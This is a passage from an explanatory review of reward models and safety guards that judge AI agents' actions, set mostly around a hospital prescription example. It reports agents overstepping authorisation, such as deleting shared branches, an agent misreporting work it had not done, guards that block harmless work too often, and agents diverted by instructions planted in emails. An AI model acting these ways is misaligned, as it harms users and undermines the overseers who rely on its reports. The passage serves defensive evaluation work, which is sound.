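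Results can also mislead a reward model. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that analyse data by writing and running programs. It found that existing PRMs missed silent errors, in which a program runs without an error message but produces the wrong result. One agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre zone around proposed roads on a map of deforestation. The program had saved an image without the zone, but a PRM marked the step correct. PRMs also penalised harmless errors too heavily. An agent that guesses the name of a column in an unfamiliar file often gets an error message, looks up the real name and carries on. The PRMs gave such guesses low scores even in runs that ended with the right answer.

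DataPRM, the judge that Qiu and colleagues trained, can check the agent's report against the data. It receives the history, the latest step with its output, and its own earlier verdicts. It can then write and run programs over several rounds to inspect the data, and query other models about documents and images. In the deforestation case, such a judge could have opened the picture. DataPRM gives 1 for a sound step, 0.5 for a mistake that the agent can correct, and 0 for a mistake that the agent can't recover from.

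The researchers tested DataPRM by having an agent make 16 attempts at each question in DABStep, a set of data-analysis problems, and letting each judge choose one. DataPRM chose correctly 40.9% of the time, compared with 38.0% for a majority vote and 29.1% for a mathematics PRM with 18 times as many parameters. A smaller mathematics PRM scored 29.6% when choosing from four attempts but only 24.0% when choosing from 16, because the extra attempts gave it more chances to pick a wrong answer that looked good.

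It is less clear how much of DataPRM's advantage comes from running programs to check steps. With four attempts, a version that only reasoned in writing scored 33.8%, and a version that could run programs over several rounds scored 36.7%. With sixteen, the gap shrank to 0.9 points (38.9% against 39.8%). Giving half marks for correctable mistakes added another 0.4 points with four attempts and 1.1 with sixteen. These gains are modest, and the labels behind them came from a language model that agreed with human experts on 86 of 100 checked steps.

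The three-way scale suits a workspace where the worst outcome of a bad guess is an error message. An agent that guesses a column name should get 0.5. An agent that guesses a bank account number has made the same kind of mistake, but it should get 0 if it has already sent the money. A judge can't score these actions properly without knowing whether their effects can be undone, which depends on the system the agent is working in.

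DataPRM also judges a step after it has run, which is too late for the ticket. But the same kind of investigation would be useful earlier. Before a renewal at the usual dose went through, a judge with permission to read the patient's record could look up the kidney test, even if the agent hadn't fetched it. This would partly solve the problem of hidden information, provided that the judge could only read. A judge that could run arbitrary programs on a live system would be another agent whose actions somebody would have to check.

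### Choosing between two tool calls

Clicking on websites and analysing data are narrow domains, and many agents mostly call other software. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has 984 test cases for judges of such calls. Each contains a history, descriptions of the available tools, and two possible next actions, one correct and one plausible but incorrect. The judge must pick the better action, so guessing would score 50%.

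The incorrect actions came from two procedures. In one, an agent followed a known good solution up to some step and then proposed its own next action, which was used as the incorrect action if it differed in substance from the solution's. In the other, the agent worked freely until it failed, and a language model with access to a reference solution then found the first wrong step and wrote a correction. The second procedure produces more realistic histories, but its labels depend on the model correctly identifying that step. Three language models then voted on every pair of correct and incorrect actions. The researchers kept a pair if all three agreed with the label, dropped it if all three disagreed, and sent some of the pairs with split votes to people. In a sample of 100 verified cases, human judgement agreed with 96.

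They tested 17 judges, and the table gives the accuracy of eight. It shows one of the four source collections, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), separately because BFCL changes the results so much.

| Judge | Average of all four | BFCL | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolPRM-GRPO, trained for this task | 78.6% | 86.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 75.1% | 45.9% | 84.8% |
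| GPT-5 | 74.4% | 44.1% | 84.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 73.2% | 40.8% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63.0% | 35.2% | 72.3% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 53.6% | 43.2% | 57.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 50.9% | 53.0% | 50.2% |
| Web-Shepherd | 49.2% | 37.5% | 53.1% |

Web-Shepherd, which did well on websites, does no better than chance here, and neither does Math-Shepherd. What these models learned about good steps doesn't carry over to a new kind of action. A hospital should therefore expect little from a reward model trained on web pages until someone has tested it on hospital software.

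ToolPRM-GRPO, a four-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, has the best average score. But its lead comes entirely from BFCL, which also supplied part of its training data. On the other three collections, the commercial models are about eight points ahead. The result is good for such a small model, but it isn't evidence that specialized training beats general ability.

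An example from BFCL suggests why most judges did worse than guessing on it. A user asks an agent to find files with "test" in their names and copy them into a backup folder. The incorrect action copies the files straight away, using their full paths. In this system, the copy command works only on items in the current folder, so the correct action is to change folders first. Copying looks closer to what the user asked for, so a judge that scores actions by how well they match the request will consistently prefer it. To choose correctly, the judge has to read the tool's description and work out from the history which folder the agent is in.

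GPT-5 and Claude-4.5-haiku were two of the three models that voted on the labels, yet on BFCL each disagreed with the labels more than half the time. Some of these disagreements could come from split votes that people settled. The rest would mean that either the models' verdicts changed with the wording of the question or some of the BFCL labels need rechecking.

Li and colleagues used various judges to choose among eight candidates on two of the source collections. Judges that were more accurate on the benchmark helped the agent more, and those below 50% often made it worse. But the benchmark always includes one good action. In the prescription example with the doctor out of reach, every option has something wrong with it, and a high score for picking the better of two actions doesn't show that a judge can reject both.

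### Whether judges use the history

A judge can solve the copying example only by reading what came before. In many other cases, such as routine renewals, it could look accurate without using the history.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar in mathematics by altering what reward models could read. In one experiment, a small Llama model wrote eight solutions to each problem and an ORM chose one. The table shows how often the ORM chose a correct solution, averaged over four problem sets.

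| What the ORM read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 24.8% |
| The question and the whole solution | 35.2% |
| The solution without the question | 32.2% |
| The question and the second half of the solution | 32.2% |
| The question and the first half of the solution | 32.6% |
| The solution with a question from another problem | 24.0% |

Removing the question eliminated only three of the ten points that the ORM had added. With another pair of models, the drop was smaller, from 66.5% to 66.1%, but the reward model had added only two points there. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly check whether a solution is internally consistent, and hardly need the question it is meant to answer.

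The models do use the question, and their scores change when it clashes with the solution. In the last row of the table, a wrong question did more damage to the ORM than a missing one, wiping out the whole benefit. In separate tests, putting random numbers into the question also changed the scores a great deal, especially on school arithmetic. The models can work without the question because a written solution usually repeats the facts it uses, so most of the problem can be reconstructed from the answer.

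An agent's action often doesn't mention the facts that make it right or wrong. For example, "Renew at the usual dose" doesn't mention the kidney test result that could make that dose wrong. If the result is missing from the history, the renewal is consistent with everything that remains, so a reward model that checks for contradictions will find none. Such a model may reliably detect that an agent has opened the wrong patient's record but often miss that it never checked the laboratory results.

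Parts of an agent's record do disappear in practice. Long runs exceed what a model can read at once, so systems shorten the earlier parts, and an agent may hand part of a task to another agent and receive only the result. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) measured how this affects learned judges, using about 2,200 cases from four collections that cover the correctness of steps, safety and comparisons between runs. Seven language models judged each case under four sets of instructions. They then judged the same run with part of the record hidden, and finally with the hidden part restored.

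When a single high-level action replaced several smaller ones, the judges lost 31.0% of the verdicts they had gotten right with the full record. They lost 30.9% when the record omitted a second agent's work, and 20.3% when it omitted the earlier history. In the last condition, a marker replaced the earlier events, with no written summary, and the recent events stayed in full, including the last tool call and its result. A good summary might do less damage, but a bad one could do more by leaving out the decisive fact without any sign that something was missing.

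When judges lost a correct verdict, those that answered directly tended to give a wrong one, while those that first had to cite their evidence or review their own verdict more often declined to answer. For example, in going from judging steps to judging high-level actions, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 18.3% of its correct verdicts when it answered directly and 33.2% when it had to cite evidence. A judge that says it can't tell may be safer even if it loses more correct verdicts, because the system can then ask a person.

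Restoring the hidden records recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts and spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived. This is good evidence that the judges had been using the records. The surviving verdicts are harder to interpret. A judge may have been right to keep its verdict because the hidden events didn't matter, or it may have reached the correct answer without events that did matter, perhaps by assuming that the run was typical. The overall percentages can't separate these cases, because the researchers hid whole stretches of the record rather than only the fact that decided each verdict.

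### Testing a particular judge

A hospital could test whether its judge uses the history by deleting a decisive record from some histories and comparing the scores. If the judge gives the usual dose 0.1 with an abnormal kidney test in the history and 0.9 without it, the judge was using the test. That result also shows that the judge will approve a renewal when there is no recent test, which may be a fault. If the hospital's rules require a recent test, a good judge should score the renewal low both times, first because the result is abnormal and then because it is missing. An unchanged score therefore doesn't show whether the judge used the test.

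Replacing the record avoids this. The tester can build matched pairs like those of Chen and colleagues, which differ only in whether the kidney test is normal. Swapping entire histories between two patients is quicker, but it tends to create obvious contradictions, such as the wrong name on the prescription. The mathematics models detected when a question and a solution didn't belong together, so a careless swap could change a judge's score even if the judge hadn't understood either history.

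It isn't enough for the score to move, either. Here are invented scores from a judge that does react to the kidney test:

| | Renew at the usual dose | Ask the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal kidney test | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Abnormal kidney test | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The usual dose drops by 0.15 when the test is abnormal, which looks like sensitivity to the history. But asking the doctor drops by the same amount, so the usual dose still wins. This judge has learned that patients with abnormal tests are worrying, not that the test changes what the agent should do. If $h$ and $h'$ are the histories with the normal and the abnormal test, and $a$ and $b$ are the two actions, the quantity to look at is

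$$\left[R(h, a) - R(h, b)\right] - \left[R(h', a) - R(h', b)\right].$$

For the judge in the table, the value is 0.25 − 0.25, or zero. It is also zero for any judge that ignores the history, or that adds a score for the situation to a score for the action. A positive value is not enough for a judge that chooses between these two actions, because the second bracket has to be negative for asking to score higher. For a judge that blocks actions, the two scores for the usual dose have to fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

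The tester needs some controls to interpret the results. Scoring an unchanged history several times shows how much the judge's scores vary when nothing has changed, and changing an irrelevant record of similar length, such as the patient's blood group, shows how much they shift after any edit. The tester should also place the kidney test five, fifty and two hundred steps back, and shorten the histories the way the live system does. A judge could pass every test on short, complete records and still fail once the system had cut the relevant line.

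Developers can run these tests without waiting for a rare accident or for a patient to be harmed. A pharmacist can identify the decisive record in an ordinary prescription renewal, and a program can generate versions of the case with that record changed. But the tests cover only the records someone thought to change, so a judge that handles kidney results perfectly may still overlook an allergy.

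## Judging whether an action is safe and authorised before it runs

A model that scores progress can give a high score to an action that should never run. Pressing "buy" completes the task, and so does renewing the prescription at the usual dose. A guard model judges, before an action runs, whether it would cause harm or go beyond what somebody has permitted. Its input is the request, the history, the tool descriptions and the proposed action. In the hospital example, a good guard would block the usual dose as dangerous and the lower dose as unauthorised, but let the agent ask the doctor. It would also let the agent read the record a tenth time, since this is harmless even though it makes no progress.

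The first guard models were text filters. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, for example, check what users and chatbots write for harmful content. But a dangerous tool call often contains no harmful text. An instruction to send bank details to an address, for instance, reads the same whether the address belongs to the customer or a thief. In tests on simulated banking, travel and office tasks, Llama Guard caught 22% of the unsafe actions and Qwen3Guard caught fewer than 2%.

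### A verdict on each tool call

Those tests come from *ToolSafe* by Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), who built a benchmark, TS-Bench, and trained a guard, TS-Guard. They collected agents' runs on four existing sets of safety tests and labelled every tool call as safe, controversial or unsafe. They also labelled whether the user's request was harmful and whether the action was connected to an outsider's attack, such as an instruction planted in an email the agent reads. About 2,200 of the labelled calls are for training and 7,200 for testing.

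TS-Guard has seven billion parameters. It writes a short analysis and then predicts all three labels: the harmfulness of the request ($h$), the link to an attack ($v$) and the safety of the action ($y$). Its training reward is

$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\mathbf{1}[\hat h \ne h] + \mathbf{1}[\hat v \ne v] + \mathbf{1}[\hat y \ne y]\right),$$

where each bracket counts 1 if the prediction is wrong. Training on all three labels produced fewer false alarms than training on the safety label alone. But a response that understands the request and spots the attack, then passes the unsafe action anyway, still earns two thirds of the reward. Passing an unsafe action also costs no more than flagging a harmless one, which is hard to defend where the unsafe action could injure somebody.

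On the banking, travel and office tasks from the AgentDojo collection, GPT-4o caught every unsafe action, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 62% of the safe ones. TS-Guard caught 89% of the unsafe actions and flagged about 7% of the safe ones. These results count a rating of "controversial" as a reason to block. If a system let controversial actions through, TS-Guard would catch only 53% of the unsafe ones. TS-Guard gave this rating to more than a third of the unsafe actions, although none of the actions in the collection is labelled "controversial", and whoever installs it has to decide how the system should handle them.

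Mou and colleagues then attached the guard to working agents in two ways. In the first, the run ended as soon as the guard flagged an action. In the second, called TS-Flow, the agent received the guard's analysis before the action ran and could revise its plan. The table shows results on AgentDojo, where attackers try to divert the agent from the user's task.

| Agent | Use of TS-Guard | Successful attacks | User's tasks completed |
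|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | Ends the run | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o | Gives feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Ends the run | 1.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Gives feedback | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Ending the run also ends the user's task, so fewer tasks get done. With feedback, the GPT-4o agent completed far more tasks than it had with no guard, because the attacks had been diverting it. The Qwen agent, which was diverted by fewer attacks, gained almost nothing. Across all their tests, Mou and colleagues report that TS-Flow cut harmful tool calls by 65% on average and raised the completion of ordinary tasks under attack by about 10%. A hospital whose runs are rarely attacked is unlikely to see that rise in completed tasks, because few of its tasks would be diverted in the first place, and it would still have to deal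 with false alarms.

The content of the feedback mattered too. On another set of attacks, 26% succeeded when the Qwen agent received only the safety rating, compared with 7% when it received the whole analysis. The analysis evidently helped the agent, whether or not it described what had produced the verdict.

### Several endings for one history

A guard can learn shortcuts from its training data. If most unsafe examples involve payments, it may flag every payment. If all the unsafe examples come after a suspicious email, it may flag everything the agent does after reading one, including refusing to follow the email's instructions.

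Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, generated training data designed to make these shortcuts fail. A language model plans a task around some risk and picks one action, the anchor, where the agent will first do something unsafe. It then writes out the whole run, playing both the agent and the tools. Next, the generator returns to the point just before the anchor and writes two more endings. In one, the agent refuses. In the other, it recognises the risk and continues with the task in a safe way. If $\tau^U$ is the unsafe trajectory, $i^*$ the anchor and $P$ the plan, the new trajectories are

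$$\tau^m = \tau^U_{<i^*} \circ \text{ReRoll}(P_{\ge i^*}, m), \qquad m \in \{\text{refuse}, \text{aware}\},$$

where $\circ$ joins the old beginning to the new ending. All three trajectories have the same history up to the anchor, so a guard that looked only at the history would have to give the same verdict on all three next actions. The generator also writes a separate run that uses the same tools for a harmless purpose.

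In the hospital, the shared history would end with the abnormal kidney test, and the three endings might be renewing at the usual dose, declining to renew, and asking the doctor. SameFact's pairs differ from these branches by keeping the action and changing one fact in the history. A guard could judge all three endings correctly without using the test result, by learning that the usual dose is unsafe and questions are safe. Detecting this shortcut requires a fourth run in which the test is normal and the same renewal is fine. The generator's harmless runs may not include such a case, so a hospital would do better to build both kinds of comparison deliberately.

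StepGuard, a model with four billion parameters, learns to predict the safety label $Y$ and the source of the risk $R$. Its reward is

$$r = 0.5\,\mathbf{1}[\hat Y = Y] + 0.5\,\mathbf{1}[\hat Y = Y]\,\mathbf{1}[\hat R = R].$$

The reward is 0 for a wrong verdict, 0.5 for a correct verdict alone, and 1 for a correct verdict with the correct source. Unlike TS-Guard's reward, it gives no credit for a good diagnosis when the verdict is wrong.

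After a first round of training on worked examples, StepGuard was overcautious. It judged 91.1% of unsafe cases correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. Reinforcement learning scores each response by its advantage $A$, which here means its reward compared with the rewards of other responses to the same case. To even out the two kinds of error, Zheng and colleagues multiply this advantage by two weights, $A' = c\,\omega A$. The weight $c$ is larger for whichever class is rarer in the current batch. The weight $\omega$ depends on the gap in accuracy, $\Delta = \text{Acc}_{\text{safe}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{unsafe}}$:

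$$\omega_{\text{safe}} = 1 + \lambda \max(-\Delta, 0), \qquad \omega_{\text{unsafe}} = 1 + \lambda \max(\Delta, 0).$$

They set $\lambda = 2$. In practice, they measure $\Delta$ from a target, ignore very small gaps and cap the weights. With the accuracies above and a target of zero, $\Delta$ is −0.218, so each safe case counts about 1.4 times as much as it otherwise would. The extra weight disappears as the gap closes.

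| Training | Safe cases correct | Unsafe cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Then ordinary reinforcement learning | 75.3% | 88.3% |
| Then reinforcement learning with the weights | 78.4% | 86.4% |

Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the weights reduce false alarms but increase misses from 11.7% to 13.6% of unsafe cases. That trade-off may suit an office assistant. A hospital might well prefer a guard that recognises unsafe actions better than safe ones, and its developers could get one by moving the target away from zero.

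### What StepGuard's averages contain

StepGuard's average accuracy on single actions is 84.8%, the highest among the open-weight guard models compared, followed by TS-Guard at 84.0%. StepGuard's figure averages its scores on two parts of TS-Bench: 95.7% on AgentDojo tasks and 73.8% on AgentHarm, where users ask for something harmful. About 71% of the AgentDojo actions are safe, so a guard that approved everything would score about 71% there. On the AgentHarm actions, the text filter Llama Guard scored higher than StepGuard, at 82.2%. When the researchers added 1,000 examples of harmful intent to StepGuard's training, its average rose to 88.2%, so its weak AgentHarm result was probably due in part to missing training data.

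The results with a working agent also vary. Each cell below gives the figure for the agent alone, then the figure for the agent with StepGuard.

| Test | Successful attacks, or harm score for AgentHarm | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1% → 1.2% | 89.7% → 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% → 9.3% | 73.3% → 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 → 3.4 | 70.9% → 52.8% |

Zheng and colleagues report that StepGuard reduces successful attacks by 77.3% and lowers utility, the share of ordinary tasks completed, by 2.8 points. Those figures are averages over AgentDojo and AgentDyn, which has longer and less predictable tasks. Utility did not fall on AgentDojo but fell by 6.6 points on AgentDyn. On AgentHarm, which the averages leave out, the agent could no longer complete about a quarter of the ordinary tasks it had completed without StepGuard. Each check took 0.6 seconds, and all the checks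 together took about 7% of the time spent on an AgentDojo task.

The researchers also read all 575 of StepGuard's mistakes on the fixed test sets. Of the 307 false alarms, 44% involved harmless uses of sensitive tools, and another 26% involved suspicious material that the agent had handled safely. The branching data was meant to prevent these mistakes, so it hasn't removed the shortcuts. The 268 misses were more varied. Breaches of authorisation or privacy made up 17.5%, as did risks that built up over several steps. In one case, StepGuard approved an agent that was submitting academic work under another person's identity, apparently because there was no planted instruction, data leak or damage to a system.

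### Continue, ask or stop

An unsafe action often has a lead-up, and a guard that labels each action only as safe or unsafe doesn't learn when to step in. If it does so at the first faint suspicion, it interrupts a lot of harmless work. If it waits for certainty, the money may have gone. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STEPSAFE*, trained a guard on the timing as well as the verdict. They mark three points in every unsafe trajectory:

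- The signal, $s$, is the first action at which the risk is visible from the history.
- The boundary, $b$, is the first action that itself violates the policy.
- The last preventable step, $h$, is the last action at which stepping in still prevents the harm.

These always come in the order $s \le b \le h$, although two or all three can fall on the same action. StepSafe can let an action continue, pause the task to ask for clarification, or stop the action. The reward for each choice depends on the stage.

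| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal, or anywhere in a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal until just before the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, if a later step could still prevent the harm | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

A reward for the run as a whole would punish a correct "continue" at the start because of a miss at the end. Training therefore compares each response only with others to the same action after the same history. If $\sigma_i$ is the table's reward for response $i$ and there are $n$ responses, the advantage is

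$$A_i = \sigma_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne i} \sigma_k.$$

Suppose the guard produces three responses just after the signal: continue, ask and stop. Their rewards are −1, 1 and 0.5, and their advantages are −1.75, 1.25 and 0.5. Training makes asking more likely, stopping slightly more likely and continuing much less likely. If all the responses agree, every advantage is zero and the comparison does not change the guard, even if they are all wrong.

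Safe steps present another difficulty because they contain no violation to explain. Gu and colleagues have the model use its own false alarms to write rules, each describing when a certain kind of alarm is unfounded. They keep a rule only if it dismisses at least half of a sample of those false alarms and none of the comparable violations. During training, a copy of the model that is given these rules and the correct labels helps guide the model's reasoning. In a test on 327 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe run of the same task, adding this guidance raised the share of pairs in which StepSafe judged both runs correctly from 68.2% to 75.5%.

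The rewards still contain a judgement about risk. Suppose an action has probability $p$ of being the last chance to prevent harm and is otherwise harmless. The expected reward is $1 - 2p$ for continuing and $2p - 1$ for stopping, so stopping is better only if $p$ is above 50%. Training lowers this threshold to roughly 15% by giving half of the total weight to the steps that need intervention, which make up about 15% of the data. A hospital might want the agent stopped at 1%. When Gu and colleagues raised the reward for correctly continuing from 1 to 1.25, the share of safe runs that StepSafe did not interrupt rose from 80.0% to 84.3%, but the share of unsafe runs it failed to stop in time also rose, from 27.6% to 32.4%. A hospital would want to change the rewards in the opposite direction.

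### Youden's J

To compare guards, Gu and colleagues use Youden's J, which combines the two kinds of error in one number:

$$J = \text{recall} + \text{utility} - 1.$$

Recall is the share of unsafe runs that the guard flags, and utility here is the share of safe runs in which it never raises an alarm. A guard that flags every run has a recall of 1 and a utility of 0, so its J is 0. A guard that flags nothing, or flags runs at random, also has a J of 0. A perfect guard has a J of 1, or 100 on the researchers' scale.

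The four-billion-parameter StepSafe flags 73.0% of unsafe runs and leaves 80.0% of safe runs alone, for a J of 53.0. The corresponding figures for StepGuard, the best earlier open-weight guard in the comparison, are 67.7% and 78.5%, for a J of 46.2. The table shows how often each guard intervened by the last preventable step. This differs slightly from recall, which also counts late alarms, so J can't be calculated exactly from the first two columns.

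| Guard | Unsafe runs caught in time | Safe runs left alone | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 82.0% | 82.5% | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 77.8% | 88.5% | 64.0 |
| StepSafe, eight billion parameters | 78.3% | 74.8% | 54.4 |
| StepSafe, four billion parameters | 72.4% | 80.0% | 53.0 |
| StepGuard | 67.3% | 78.5% | 46.2 |
| TS-Guard | 60.6% | 75.8% | 37.2 |
| ShieldAgent | 95.3% | 34.7% | 30.8 |

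The two commercial models did better overall than any of the specialized guards, without special training for this task. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol let 18% of the unsafe runs through and interrupted 17.5% of the safe ones. ShieldAgent missed fewer than 5% of the unsafe runs but interrupted about two thirds of the safe ones. It has the lowest J in this table because J weights the two kinds of error equally, but ShieldAgent might be the better choice for an action that could kill somebody and that a person could quickly double-check.

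### The prescription, stage by stage

Suppose the hospital's agent has fetched the abnormal kidney test and is about to renew at the usual dose anyway. With StepSafe's definitions, the run might divide up like this:

| Proposed action | Stage | Verdict with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open the record, look up the drug, fetch the kidney test | Before the signal | Continue |
| Enter the usual dose on the renewal form | Signal | Ask |
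| Submit the form to the pharmacy | Boundary | Stop |
| Confirm the renewal when the pharmacy system asks | Last preventable step | Stop |

While the agent is filling in the form, nothing has left the hospital, and the agent can easily ask whether the doctor still wants the usual dose. Submitting the form is the first unsafe act, but the agent can still withdraw the form. Once the agent confirms, the pharmacy may hand over the drug. The agent's other mistake, renewing at a lower dose without permission, has the same stages, and the signal is the changed dose on the form.

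If the agent never fetched the kidney test, the guard has to detect a missing check instead of a bad result. StepSafe's list of violations includes skipping a required safety procedure, but the guard can detect this only if the hospital's policy, which it takes as input along with the history, requires a recent test for a renewal.

The example also shows two weaknesses in the rewards. First, asking at the last preventable step earns −1, as if it were no better than letting the action run, but asking protects the patient as well as stopping does if the pause holds until the doctor answers. Second, stopping at that step always earns +1, even if the patient needs the drug tonight and nobody can reach the doctor. The table has no entry for the harm of doing nothing, which in medicine can be as serious as the harm from a wrong dose.

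The experiments also did not test whether asking a question helps. StepSafe learned from recorded runs, which end when the guard asks a question, so nobody answers it. Its utility figure counts safe runs that raised no alarm, while the figures for TS-Guard and StepGuard count tasks that a running agent finished.

### Separate scores for coherence and safety

A guard's approval doesn't mean that an action is good, so a system also needs to judge the action's quality. *AURA* (Adak, Chatterjee and colleagues, AAAI 2026) trains a process reward model that gives every step two scores. One is for coherence, meaning that the step follows from the earlier ones. The other is for safety in the situation, because an action can be possible and sensible in itself but dangerous where it takes place. In the paper's opening example, an assistant suggests that a user who is driving reply to a friend's text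 message straight away.

To choose among several answers, Adak and colleagues add the two scores together and average them over the $t$ steps:

$$S = \frac{1}{t} \sum_{j=1}^{t} \left(E^{(j)}_{\text{coherence}} + E^{(j)}_{\text{safety}}\right).$$

Suppose a seven-step plan has one dangerous step with a safety score of 0, and all its other safety and coherence scores are 1. Its total is 13/7, or about 1.86. Another plan is entirely safe but scores 0.8 for coherence at every step, so its total is 1.80. The dangerous plan therefore scores higher. Requiring a minimum safety score for every step would rule it out.

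The paper reports that AURA cut the success rate of conversations designed to draw out harmful answers by up to half. But AURA judges steps of written reasoning, so this result is weak evidence of how well the two scores would work on tool calls.

### Tests that language models wrote

Dangerous actions are rare in real records, so developers of these guards had language models write or label most of their data. For StepGuard, a single model, GLM-5.1, planned the scenarios, simulated the agent and the tools, labelled the steps and checked the results. If GLM-5.1 is wrong about what a doctor may delegate, the same error can affect the scenario, the label and the check. In one large batch, only 31% of the generated groups passed all the filters. But filtering for clear and consistent cases also tends to remove the doubtful ones, which a guard will have to judge in use.

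One language model labelled StepSafe's signals, boundaries and last preventable steps, and another checked the labels. For unsafe runs, the labelling model reads the whole trajectory, including the harm at the end, so it may mark an early sign where a careful person at the time would have seen nothing unusual. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the start of the window is subjective, so they measure timing mainly from the last preventable step, and in some tests from the boundary. J doesn't depend on any of these labels because it uses the benchmarks' own verdicts on whole runs, so the comparison of 53.0 with 46.2 is more reliable than the claims about timing. AURA's step labels also come from a language model, GPT-4o.

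The best check against human judgement covers only 100 runs, which Zheng and colleagues took from an NVIDIA dataset that their generator had no part in. People inspected each run and labelled it by what the agent actually did. StepGuard judged 82 runs correctly, with 88% accuracy on the unsafe runs and 76% on the safe ones. TS-Guard judged 56 correctly, when guessing would get about 50. The comparison is a little unfair to TS-Guard, which was trained to judge single actions and here had to judge whole runs. But TS-Guard had scored 92% on the AgentDojo actions in TS-Bench, so a high score on one benchmark is a poor guide to performance on another. StepGuard's accuracy on whole runs also varied, at 89.2% on one collection and 71.2% on another.

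There is better evidence that guards can handle unfamiliar dangers, at least within a family of similar tests. A version of StepGuard trained on only two of eight sources of risk correctly judged 74.9% of the cases from the other six, compared with 76.8% for a version trained on all eight and 49.6% for the original model without this training.

But nearly all of those sources involve somebody hostile. In StepGuard's pool of generated data, 63% of the records concern instructions hidden in material the agent reads, and most of the rest involve other attacks or tampered tools. TS-Bench covers only two causes of an unsafe action, a malicious request and an outsider's attack. In the prescription example, the agent fails to act on a laboratory result, even though the doctor is honest and nobody has tampered with the record. StepSafe is the closest match because its categories include the agent's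 own errors, but its J doesn't show how well it handles them.

These studies contain a few cases from medicine, transport and industry. One of the collections behind TS-Bench has simulated agents for medicine, aerospace engineering and autonomous driving, each with five ordinary tasks and 40 attack tools. The medical and aerospace cases are in the test set, but the main results combine them with cases from finance, law, education and other fields. StepSafe's training data include 36 pairs of runs from healthcare and 26 from robotics and physical control. A language model wrote all of these pairs, and none of them appears in StepSafe's tests. To find out how often one of these guards would let a dangerous prescription through, a hospital would have to test the guard on cases labelled by its own pharmacists.

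## From a score to a decision: thresholds, error rates and guarantees

A hospital that uses a learned judge to block dangerous prescriptions has to pick a score below which an action doesn't run. To pick it well, the hospital needs a judge that gives better actions higher scores. The scores also have to be calibrated, which good ranking doesn't guarantee. Calibrated scores match real frequencies, so nine in ten actions scored 0.9 should be appropriate. Because even a calibrated judge can have high error rates, the hospital also needs to know how often the judge will stop appropriate actions (false alarms) and let inappropriate ones through (misses) at the chosen threshold.

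### Ranking, calibration and error rates

If a developer halves all of a judge's scores, the ranking stays the same, but an action with a 90% chance of being appropriate now scores 0.45. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster et al., 2026) measured ranking and calibration (how closely scores match actual success rates) separately for several judges. On competition mathematics, a reward model scored a successful run above a failing one about 69% of the time, but its scores were off by 18 percentage points on average. On medical exam questions, a prompted language model ranked runs about equally well, at 70%, but its scores were off by only 2 points.

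Developers can repair calibration with labelled data, by replacing each score with the success rate observed at that score. They can then derive a threshold from costs. If letting a bad action through is $H$ times as costly as stopping a good one, blocking is the cheaper choice whenever the score $s$ satisfies

$$s < \frac{H}{H + 1}.$$

With $H = 1{,}000$, the system should block any action that is less than 99.9% likely to be appropriate. The judge then has to distinguish an action that is 99.8% likely to be appropriate from one that is 99.95% likely, and an average error of 2 percentage points is far too large for that.

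Even perfect calibration doesn't determine a judge's error rates. Suppose 10,000 renewals include ten bad ones, and a calibrated judge scores 9,900 of the renewals 0.9994 and the other 100 0.96. About six of the 9,900 are bad, and four of the 100. A threshold of 0.999 stops the 100 but lets through about six of the ten bad renewals. A judge that scored every renewal 0.999 would also be calibrated, but it couldn't separate the bad ones from the good.

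The rate of false alarms can be just as surprising. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, a calibrated judge gives 99% of runs a score of 0.005 and the rest a score of 0.5. A user who rejects everything below 0.01 might expect to lose 1% of the successful runs but loses about half of them, because the low-scoring runs rarely succeed but are numerous enough to include that many successes. The only way to learn a judge's error rates is to run it at the chosen threshold on labelled cases and count its errors. Anthropic has published such counts for a judge in everyday use.

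### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It used to ask the user to approve each of these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the requests, and that people who repeatedly approve requests stop paying attention. Auto mode hands most of these approvals to a learned judge, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

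Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a prompted Claude model. It first outputs yes or no as a single token and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reads the same input again and reasons in writing before deciding. A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user to decide.

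Anthropic tested the classifier on its employees' ordinary tool calls, on real "overeager" actions, and on invented attempts to leak data. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, one agent was asked to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program) and tried to delete the copies on a shared server.

| | Ordinary calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Invented leaks missed |
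|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
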